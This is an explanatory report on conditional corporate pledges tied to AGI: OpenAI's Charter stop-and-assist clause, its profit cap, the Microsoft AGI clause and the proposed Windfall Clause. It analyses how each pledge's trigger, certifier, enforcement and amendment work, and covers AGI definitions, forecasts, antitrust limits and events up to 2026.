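# Corporate pledges triggered by AGI: OpenAI's Charter clause, the Microsoft AGI clause and windfall clauses

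## Pledges that take effect at AGI and how they are built

A conditional pledge obliges its maker to act only if a stated event happens. In the pledges that AI companies have made, or that researchers have urged them to make, the event is either the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or profits so large that no firm could expect to earn them without a comparable breakthrough. AGI loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do.

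OpenAI made three of the four main pledges of this kind. In its Charter, a page of principles published in April 2018, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it (the stop-and-assist pledge). In March 2019 it introduced a profit cap, which limited what each investor could earn and sent everything above the limit to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). The contract terms under which Microsoft's rights changed at AGI are known as the AGI clause. The fourth pledge is only a proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sketched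 a contract in which an AI firm promises in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits.

The three OpenAI pledges depend on the company's unusual legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company because investors accepted limited returns. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and held 26% of its stock when the change took effect. Microsoft held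 roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

### The case for promising early

The idea of a windfall pledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the earliest source that the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page credits. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that a firm could follow it by adopting a windfall clause. The firm would pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that equally among all people. Bostrom thought that signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling and managers and investors ignore such unlikely outcomes. He applied the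 same reasoning to states, which could agree to share the excess if one of them ever produced, say, 90% of world GDP. He also acknowledged that this loose formula would eventually have to be replaced by more precise requirements that outsiders could verify.

The Centre for the Governance of AI took up that work. The centre opened in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to a submission to REF 2021, the British assessment of university research. Cullen O'Keefe led the project and, in a mid-2019 talk, described the clause as an "ex ante commitment", one that firms accept before any of them is close to earning the profits in question. His group changed Bostrom's version to measure profits against gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' GDP in a year, so that economic growth would not make the threshold obsolete. It also replaced the single ceiling with brackets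 like those of an income tax, which leave the firm part of every extra dollar. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) quantified Bostrom's intuition about cost in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper on the same proposal. They imagined a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. Under their formula the firm would owe about $488 billion a year, and for simplicity they assumed the payments would continue forever. After discounting at roughly 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they calculated an expected cost of $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A flat 10% rate gives a figure nearer $1 billion, but the argument still holds.

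By the same method, if the firm is in 2055, five years from the windfall, and its chance of success has risen to 50%, the same promise costs it more than $1.5 trillion. A firm in that position has strong reasons to look for a way out, and it may have the money and influence to find one. When the moderator of the 2019 talk asked how anyone could hold such a powerful company to its promise, O'Keefe called this an outstanding problem in AI governance. He suggested basic precautions, such as basing the arrangement in a country with good rule of law, but did not expect his project to solve the problem.

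There are also reasons other than cost to promise early. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in the 2020 report that people bargain better over the division of wealth while circumstances are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resentful. They also expected a signatory to gain goodwill among customers, employees and governments, since signing would be a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions. This last claim is in tension with the argument about cost. If signing costs very little in expectation, a firm that does not intend to pay can sign almost as easily as a sincere one. The signal is informative only to the extent that the firm cannot escape the promise later, which depends on how the promise is drafted.

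### The six parts of a conditional pledge

A reader can take any of these promises apart by looking for six things.

- The trigger is the event or measurement that switches the promise on. It may be a state of technology, such as AGI, or a figure in a company's accounts.
- The certifier is the person or body whose finding counts as proof that the trigger has occurred.
- The obligation is what the firm must then do or stop doing.
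- The beneficiary is whoever gains if the firm keeps its word.
- The enforcer is whoever can compel the firm to perform, whether by suing it or by replacing its directors. This is often someone other than the beneficiary: "humanity" may gain from a promise, but it cannot file a lawsuit.
- The power to amend is the right to change or cancel the promise.

A weakness in any one part can make the others ineffective. A precise trigger gives little protection if the firm decides when it has occurred, and a capable enforcer can do little if the firm is allowed to rewrite the promise just before it takes effect.

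| Part | Stop-and-assist pledge (2018) | AGI clause (2019) | Profit cap (2019) | Windfall Clause (proposed 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A value-aligned, safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI | OpenAI attains AGI | An investor's returns reach the agreed limit, 100 times the investment in the first round | A firm's annual profits pass a set share of GWP |
| Certifier | None named | OpenAI's nonprofit board; from October 2025, an expert panel checking OpenAI's declaration | None named; a matter of accounts | The firm's financial statements, set against a GWP estimate from a body such as the World Bank |
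| Obligation | Stop competing with the rival and assist it | Microsoft's licences and commercial terms do not extend to AGI | Pass the excess to the nonprofit | Donate a rising share of profits |
| Beneficiary | Humanity, through a less hurried path to AGI | OpenAI, and through it the nonprofit's mission | OpenAI's nonprofit | Humanity, through a distributor that receives the money |
| Enforcer | None named | Either company, as a party to the contract | The nonprofit, whose board controlled the company | The distributor, as the other party to the contract |
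| Power to amend | Not addressed in the Charter, which is OpenAI's own document | Both companies together; they dropped the clause in April 2026 | OpenAI, which reserved a right to update its structure | Signatory and distributor, as parties to the contract |

The stop-and-assist pledge has the most gaps. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", so firm terms would not exist until a rival was already close to building AGI. OpenAI would then be negotiating when it had the most to give up, and would have lost the advantage of promising early.

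Unlike the other pledges, the AGI clause takes nothing from OpenAI when it is triggered. Instead, Microsoft loses access to the most valuable technology. Yet VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* reported that the decision belonged to the board of OpenAI's own nonprofit. Revised terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025 kept its exclusive rights until AGI but required an independent panel to verify any declaration. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* put it, so reaching AGI no longer affected the contract. Because Microsoft had money at stake, this was the most closely policed of the OpenAI pledges, but the two companies could also end the clause by agreement, without consulting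 any of the people OpenAI had said it was building AGI to benefit.

The profit cap depends on returns alone, but it belongs with the other AGI pledges because OpenAI expected AGI to produce those returns. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI hoped to work out how to make a long-term return "only once we've created safe AGI", and it predicted that success would generate orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff. It also declared itself "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but warned that it might update the implementation as the world changed.

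OpenAI has since used similar language about its principles in general. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed five, the last being "adaptability". He promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but this gives nobody the power to prevent a change. He did not promise that OpenAI would stand aside for a rival, and only said he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported this as the end of the stop-and-assist pledge, although Altman did not mention the Charter and so did not expressly withdraw the pledge.

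### What the Charter means by AGI

In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough to state an ambition, but anyone certifying that AGI had arrived would need to find a way to measure almost every term in it.

"Highly autonomous" needs a rule for how long a system must work without a person stepping in and how much correction it may need. "Outperform" could refer to the quality of the work, its speed or its price, and a system that produces mediocre reports at a hundredth of the usual cost outperforms humans on price but not on quality. "Humans" might mean the average worker in a job, a trained specialist or the best person alive. The plural "systems" leaves open whether a collection of narrow programs counts or one system has to do everything.

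"Most" is harder still, because the answer depends on what the certifier counts. A system that could do all desk work and no physical work might pass if the certifier counts wages but fail if it counts hours, or pass by tasks but fail by occupations. "Economically valuable" is also hard to apply, because prices respond to the technology. Once a machine can do a job almost for free, people spend less on that job, and its share of the economy may shrink. If the test weights work by current spending, an AI's score could therefore fall as it took over more work. Fixing the weights at some past year would solve this, but the system would then be judged against an outdated economy.

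OpenAI described AGI in more than one way even in its early years. When it announced the Microsoft investment in July 2019, it described an AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A system that excelled in twenty sciences but could not run a warehouse or care for a patient could meet that description and still fall short of the Charter's. A system slightly better than the typical employee at most jobs might satisfy the Charter without reaching world-expert level in anything.

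The software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) found that the Charter's definition of AGI had not changed since at least March 2019, and observed that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete one. OpenAI and Microsoft sought one in their 2023 agreement, which, according to a report by the news site The Information that Willison quotes, tied AGI to systems with the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but to judge the "ability to generate" it, someone still has to estimate profits that OpenAI has not yet earned.

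The stop-and-assist pledge also requires a forecast. It applies when a rival "comes close" to AGI, and the Charter's example of a typical condition is a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. A certifier would have to decide what AGI is and then estimate, from outside, how soon another organisation was likely to build it.

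## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

The stop-and-assist pledge takes up two sentences of the Charter, under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If one leading developer withdrew and put its resources behind another, both would have less reason to hurry. The pledge also matched how OpenAI's leaders described their purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Greg Brockman, now the company's president, as once saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

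Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had argued for such a promise. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, his notes show that he wanted a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter, under which OpenAI would donate its resources to a firm that came closer to building AGI safely. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, the rival most likely to qualify.

### Which rivals qualify

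The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". A developer might count as value-aligned because it shares OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity, or because it has good values more broadly. A national laboratory could take great care over safety and still build AGI for the advantage of one country. "Safety-conscious" could refer to a developer's published policies, the money and staff it devotes to safety, or its conduct when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Since OpenAI appointed no outside certifier, its own board and executives would make these judgements about a competitor.

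An assessor's verdict on Anthropic's record in 2026 would depend on whether they cared more about firm promises or about resisting misuse. In February Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. The law firm Cravath (2026) noted that Anthropic would no longer promise to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the same month Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then signed its own military deal (Desmarais, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

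Company insiders disagree too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). By the start of December, however, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported.

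The pledge covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", so OpenAI remains free to race a careless developer that comes close to AGI, which is the case it had most reason to fear. OpenAI could defend this limit, since helping a reckless project might make matters worse. But it means the pledge can only end a race between developers who already take safety seriously.

### "Comes close" and "before we do"

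The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" could mean that a rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, or that a rival is close to beating OpenAI to AGI. Suppose that Anthropic had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 45% chance. If being close means having a better-than-even chance, Anthropic is close and OpenAI is not, so the pledge applies under the first reading. But Anthropic's chance of being first within those two years is only about 43%, assuming that the two chances are independent and that each company is equally likely to be ahead if both succeed. The pledge therefore does not yet apply under the second reading, which requires a better-than-even chance of being first.

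Someone has to compare OpenAI's unreleased models with its rival's, but OpenAI can see only its own. In September 2026, Amodei called for laboratories to take in third-party evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. He promised to do so at Anthropic, and WYSO reported that Altman agreed to follow. Evaluators working inside both companies could compare the models, though nobody has given them that job.

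Most of the public evidence about who was ahead in 2026 concerns business. In April, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, OpenAI told investors that it had the advantage in computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). By August, Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* described OpenAI as trying to catch up. Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation, largely because of its coding tool Claude Code, and was stressing its lead in meetings with potential investors. Altman conceded that OpenAI "did not have our best last 12 months ever". In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored very high on several difficult tests.

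A lead in products or sales does not measure how close a firm is to AGI. A firm can lead in coding tools because it chose the right product, and computing capacity may matter more to the next model than current sales do. Even a technical lead may last only months, and OpenAI did not specify in the Charter how long a rival must stay ahead or whether OpenAI could resume competing if the rival fell behind.

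### The two-year trigger in December 2026

OpenAI gave numbers for the pledge only in an example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It called this a "typical" condition that an agreement "might" contain, so a probability above 50% would not automatically trigger the pledge. "Success" could mean building AGI at all or building it safely, and the second is less likely.

The example condition can be checked against forecasts, because a forecast that gives AGI a better-than-even chance of arriving within two years has a median arrival date less than two years away. In December 2026, any forecast with a median before December 2028 meets the condition.

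Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests in conversation, language understanding, school mathematics and a video game, was August 2028. The median for the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests such as assembling a model car from its instructions, was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record.

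| Forecast, 2026 | What counts as AGI | Median date | When the two-year condition is first met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passing a set of mostly academic tests and a video game | August 2028 | August 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Harder tests, including physical assembly | October 2032 | October 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | 2045 |
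| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 2048 |

If these medians have not moved, the condition has been met since August 2026 under the weakest definition and will not be met under the strictest until the 2040s. The institute also assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely, and its dates would be later without that assumption. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

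None of these questions uses the Charter's definition. A system could pass Metaculus's easier tests for "weakly general AI" and still be far from able to do "most economically valuable work". The institute's definition is stricter than the Charter's because it covers every non-physical occupation, not just most work, but looser because it leaves out physical work. OpenAI has also loosened its own language. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or its economic value. A company could choose a strict definition to avoid the pledge or an easy one to claim success.

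The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). At that rate, the longest manageable task would become 40 to 64 times longer in two years. A system that could handle two days of skilled work in December 2026 would handle about 80 to 130 days of it by December 2028. But the measurements come mainly from software tasks that the systems complete about half the time, and someone would still have to decide whether such a system outperforms people at most work.

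Metaculus's volunteers and the institute's experts estimated when any developer, including OpenAI, will build AGI. The Charter refers to "a project", and OpenAI promised to assist "this project", so on the most natural reading one particular rival must have the better-than-even chance. One rival's chance cannot be higher than the chance that any developer succeeds. A public median later than December 2028 therefore rules out the trigger for every rival, but an earlier median does not show that any particular rival meets it.

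The two readings can differ widely. Suppose there is a 55% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years. For a named rival to have a better-than-even chance of building it first, its share of that 55% would have to exceed 91%. If the overall chance rose to 80%, the rival would still need a share above 62%. No company is likely to have such a share while several are close together, so a pledge read this way might not take effect until AGI was nearly certain and one firm was clearly ahead.

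The condition is easier to meet if the rival only has to succeed, not to be first. Leading firms use similar methods and hardware, so their chances of success tend to rise together, and several might pass 50% at about the same time. OpenAI would probably be one of them, and it would have no rule for choosing which of the others to assist.

On the broader reading, the pledge applies once it is likely that some suitable project will succeed. If three rivals each have an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58% (1 − 0.75³), although each alone is far below the threshold. If the three would succeed or fail together, the combined chance is still 25%. The broader reading fits OpenAI's stated worry, because a race can be dangerous even when nobody knows who will win it. But OpenAI promised to assist "this project", and on this reading it would have no way to tell which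 project that is.

### What stopping and assisting would involve

When OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, it had no commercial products, so stopping competition would have meant giving up a line of research. By 2026 it was selling a chatbot, coding tools and access to its models. Under a narrow reading of the promise, OpenAI would stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones. This fits the Charter's concern with "late-stage AGI development". It would still be very costly, since customers move to better models, and Mint described OpenAI's sales staff offering volume discounts to win business customers even as the company released a series of new models. Under a broad reading, OpenAI would leave the market to its rival entirely.

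"Assisting" could mean sharing models, staff or computing capacity, each of which has its own difficulties.

OpenAI could hand over model weights (the numbers that training produces), training data or research results. The rival would probably learn most from the research results, since its own systems would be built differently. Handing over weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

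OpenAI cannot transfer employees against their will. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Employees who own stock would lose heavily if OpenAI stopped competing, and they could move to a third company that had made no such pledge.

Computing capacity might be the most useful thing OpenAI could give a rival, if OpenAI's April 2026 account of its advantage over Anthropic is right. But cloud companies own much of that capacity and supply it under contract, so OpenAI would need their agreement to pass it on.

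Investors would also have a say. Tech Brew reported that the clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger under it. If that account is right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block the fullest form of its promise within about fifteen months of publishing it. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* likewise described contracts that stopped OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest backers, compete with Microsoft in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their contract several times since, so the reliability of the pledge depends on the current terms.

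Company law adds a further hurdle if assistance takes the form of a merger. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware company, and in Delaware the holders of a majority of the voting stock must generally approve a merger or the sale of substantially all of a company's assets. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, but if votes are proportional to shares, its 26% stake could not approve a merger alone. Microsoft, employees or other investors would have to vote for a transaction that gave away much of the value of their stock. A stock market listing, which Altman said in September would be delayed until 2027, would add public shareholders.

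OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to accept the help. It might refuse because it distrusted OpenAI's motives, worried about security or objected to the conditions OpenAI attached. OpenAI did not promise any particular terms, and either company could end the talks by asking for too much.

### Antitrust limits on helping a competitor

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It would not apply if OpenAI alone decided to stop training larger models, because there would be no agreement. It would apply if OpenAI signed a contract with a competitor to stop competing and hand over its technology. The "case-by-case agreements" that would make the pledge definite would therefore also expose it to a lawsuit.

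The US Supreme Court ruled against a similar agreement in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, a publisher, had competed with a local company, BRG, to offer a bar exam course in Georgia. The publisher agreed to leave the state and let BRG use its materials and brand in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the course then rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held the agreement unlawful on its face, without studying its effects in detail. An agreement under which OpenAI left frontier AI and licensed its models to Anthropic would have much the same structure, although OpenAI would presumably ask for less in return.

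OpenAI could reply that its purpose was safety, not higher prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court refused to accept a defence based on competition itself being harmful. The stop-and-assist pledge rests on that idea, at least for the last stage of AGI development. A court might distinguish unsafe engineering from a technology that its own developers call potentially catastrophic, but OpenAI would be asking it to make an exception.

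There are some lawful routes:

- **Joint research.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a joint research venture before condemning it, and partners who notify the government risk only single damages instead of the usual triple. This could cover shared safety research. It is a much less natural fit for an agreement that one partner will leave the field.
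- **Merger.** The companies would have to notify the US authorities in advance and wait while they reviewed the deal. The authorities can go to court to block mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the two companies that WYSO described as making the most capable AI systems would be an obvious target.
- **Exemption by law.** Congress could allow particular kinds of cooperation. This would protect the companies far better than an informal assurance from the Justice Department, which would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

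*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that AI companies can coordinate, and adds that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some that benefit consumers enough, and since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Amodei wants the waiver so that companies can slow down together while remaining competitors. An agreement that removed one of them from the market would need a broader exemption.

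### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in the days after its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman as chief executive. The idea did not get far.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the talks, described them in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had made first contact. He said he had been very unhappy about the proposal and that other directors had been more open to it. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

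A merger would have ended the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which was half of what OpenAI had promised in the Charter, but the board's reported purpose was to find a new chief executive. OpenAI has not said that it held the talks to fulfill the pledge. The pledge's trigger would also have been hard to meet, since few people outside either company thought that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in November 2023, and fewer still thought that it had an even chance of building AGI by the end of 2025.

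The episode suggests the pledge would be hard to carry out. OpenAI's board had unusual power at the time because the nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. Even so, the board could not complete a merger with a rival during a crisis, and within five days it had agreed to bring Altman back. Investors and employees who opposed the board did not need a legal veto because they could threaten to take the company's staff elsewhere.

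### The debate in 2026

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited the Charter's promise to assist other organisations, instead of racing them late in AGI development, as one of the features that gave the company the right incentives. Three months later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it proposed other ways to avoid a race. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, with an international body to enforce the limit. Either plan would place the same constraint on every leading developer, while the Charter's pledge applies only to OpenAI.

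By 2026, one could seriously argue that the pledge's condition had been met. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI commercially and was telling investors about its lead. One widely used forecast put a weak form of AGI less than two years away, and people at both companies were publicly warning about the speed of progress. Coxon told NPR that AI systems were "getting a lot faster very quickly" and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely.

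The argument has weak points at nearly every step. Anthropic's commercial lead did not show that it was closer to AGI. The forecast used a far less demanding definition of AGI than the Charter's and covered all developers together. Critics of Anthropic, including Coxon, would also deny that it was safety-conscious enough to qualify.

A September commentary by Tech Trenches argued that OpenAI's launch scores for Astra do not show that it met the Charter's definition of AGI, because the tests are closed problems with answer keys. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, scored Astra at 62.7% under the conditions it uses to compare models. OpenAI had published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, although GDPval's language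 is much closer to the Charter's.

The pledge applies only if another project comes close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI could credibly claim that it had already built AGI, no rival could meet that condition. OpenAI could therefore escape the pledge, without withdrawing it, by defining AGI loosely enough to include its own models.

OpenAI took none of these routes in public. When Amodei published his essay on 12 September calling on companies and governments to "pace the frontier", Altman endorsed it and matched the promise to admit evaluators. He does not mention the stop-and-assist pledge in reports of the exchange. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World. The pause temporarily stopped part of its competition with Anthropic, but OpenAI gave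 its own safety problems as the reason and did not offer Anthropic any help.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman set out a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI wanted many companies to succeed and rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". It also wanted shared standards so that cautious developers would not suffer "a competitive disadvantage".

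This is hard to reconcile with the Charter. Stopping work to assist a rival helps one project win, and in 2018 OpenAI was willing to do that for the sake of safety. There are good reasons for the change. Several well-funded companies now work on frontier models, in China as well as the United States, so one dropping out would not end the race and might leave a single company with enormous power. But shared standards need competitors and governments to cooperate, and they work only if someone can verify compliance. The main strength of the original promise was that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone else's agreement.

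Euronews and the newsletter writer caput both read OpenAI's April 2026 principles as the end of the promise, which caput's *Their principles* called "gone". But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the pledge intact. That month, OpenAI (2026) also described the five new principles as the guide to its work.

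## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI alone signed the stop-and-assist pledge, so it could leave the pledge vague. The AGI clause was in a contract with Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by early 2023. Over seven years, the two companies repeatedly revised the clause, changing what counted as AGI, who decided that it had arrived and what Microsoft would lose. They published some of these terms. Others came out in press reports or at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a few remain secret.

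| Version | Trigger | Certifier | What happens at AGI | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's licence does not cover the new technology | OpenAI's announcement; the contract itself at trial in 2026 |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI | As before | Press report, December 2024 |
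| October 2025 | An unpublished definition | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Microsoft's exclusivity, research access and revenue share end; its licence to models and products runs through 2032 | The companies' announcement |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The companies' joint statement |
| April 2026 | None announced | None announced | Payments run through 2030 up to a total cap; a non-exclusive licence runs through 2032 | The companies' announcement |

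### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 OpenAI told the public only that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's case. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

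This is the Charter's definition, except that it says "a system" instead of "systems". The singular suggests that one system has to meet the definition by itself, which is a harder test. The binding contract left the Charter's other ambiguities unresolved.

Because the wording was loose, the companies relied on OpenAI's nonprofit board to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. In his 2024 legal complaint, which HackerNoon published, Musk alleged that Microsoft benefited because the board had not found that it had.

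Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Piedmont Exedra, reporting from the trial where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026, said the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described exclusive rights that would revert to OpenAI, while Willison wrote that Microsoft's commercial rights would become "null and void". Under the mildest of these accounts, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models it already had, but under the harshest it would have lost those too, after building its own products around them.

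Reuters judged that the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. Over its three investments, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. This access let Microsoft learn more about OpenAI's unreleased models than an outside rival could, so it was in a position to dispute a declaration of AGI on the evidence.

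### The $100 billion definition

Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI, of $10 billion, came with a 2023 agreement that tied its definition of AGI to about $100 billion in profits, a figure taken from OpenAI's profit cap. The profits of early investors, including Microsoft, counted towards that total. The companies did not publish the agreement, but The Information reported the definition in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors.

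Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that target from planning documents of early 2023, which were disclosed in court. If the $92 billion and the $100 billion in the AGI test cover the same entitlements, nearly all of the money in the test was Microsoft's own return. OpenAI could not then cut Microsoft off until it had technology that could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full, so a clause that began as a limit on Microsoft's rights had largely become a protection for its investment.

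The protection was incomplete because OpenAI could in principle have claimed AGI based on a profit forecast, before Microsoft received the money.

The sum may also have been growing. According to California Insider, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board stated that the $92 billion target would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it, on top of adjustments for inflation. Three such increases would bring it to about $159 billion before inflation, and four to about $191 billion. It is not publicly known whether the AGI test rose with the target.

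Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do. Several firms could build systems that outperform people at most work, and competition between them could push prices so low that none earned $100 billion. A firm could also earn that much from a popular product that fell well short of AGI. *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) called reaching the figure a tall task for OpenAI, which had no path to profitability in sight.

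### The expert panel

By 2025 each company had bargaining power over the other. OpenAI alone decided when it had reached AGI, which Fortune (2025) described as a possible leverage point for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. But OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the restructuring by the end of the year.

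The companies announced a non-binding memorandum on 11 September, in a statement Microsoft (2025) published without any terms, and a definitive agreement on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the result, and the announcement that Microsoft and OpenAI issued treated them differently:

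- **Models and products.** Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, including for models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, lasted "until" AGI.
- **Research.** Access to OpenAI's confidential development methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights and architecture.
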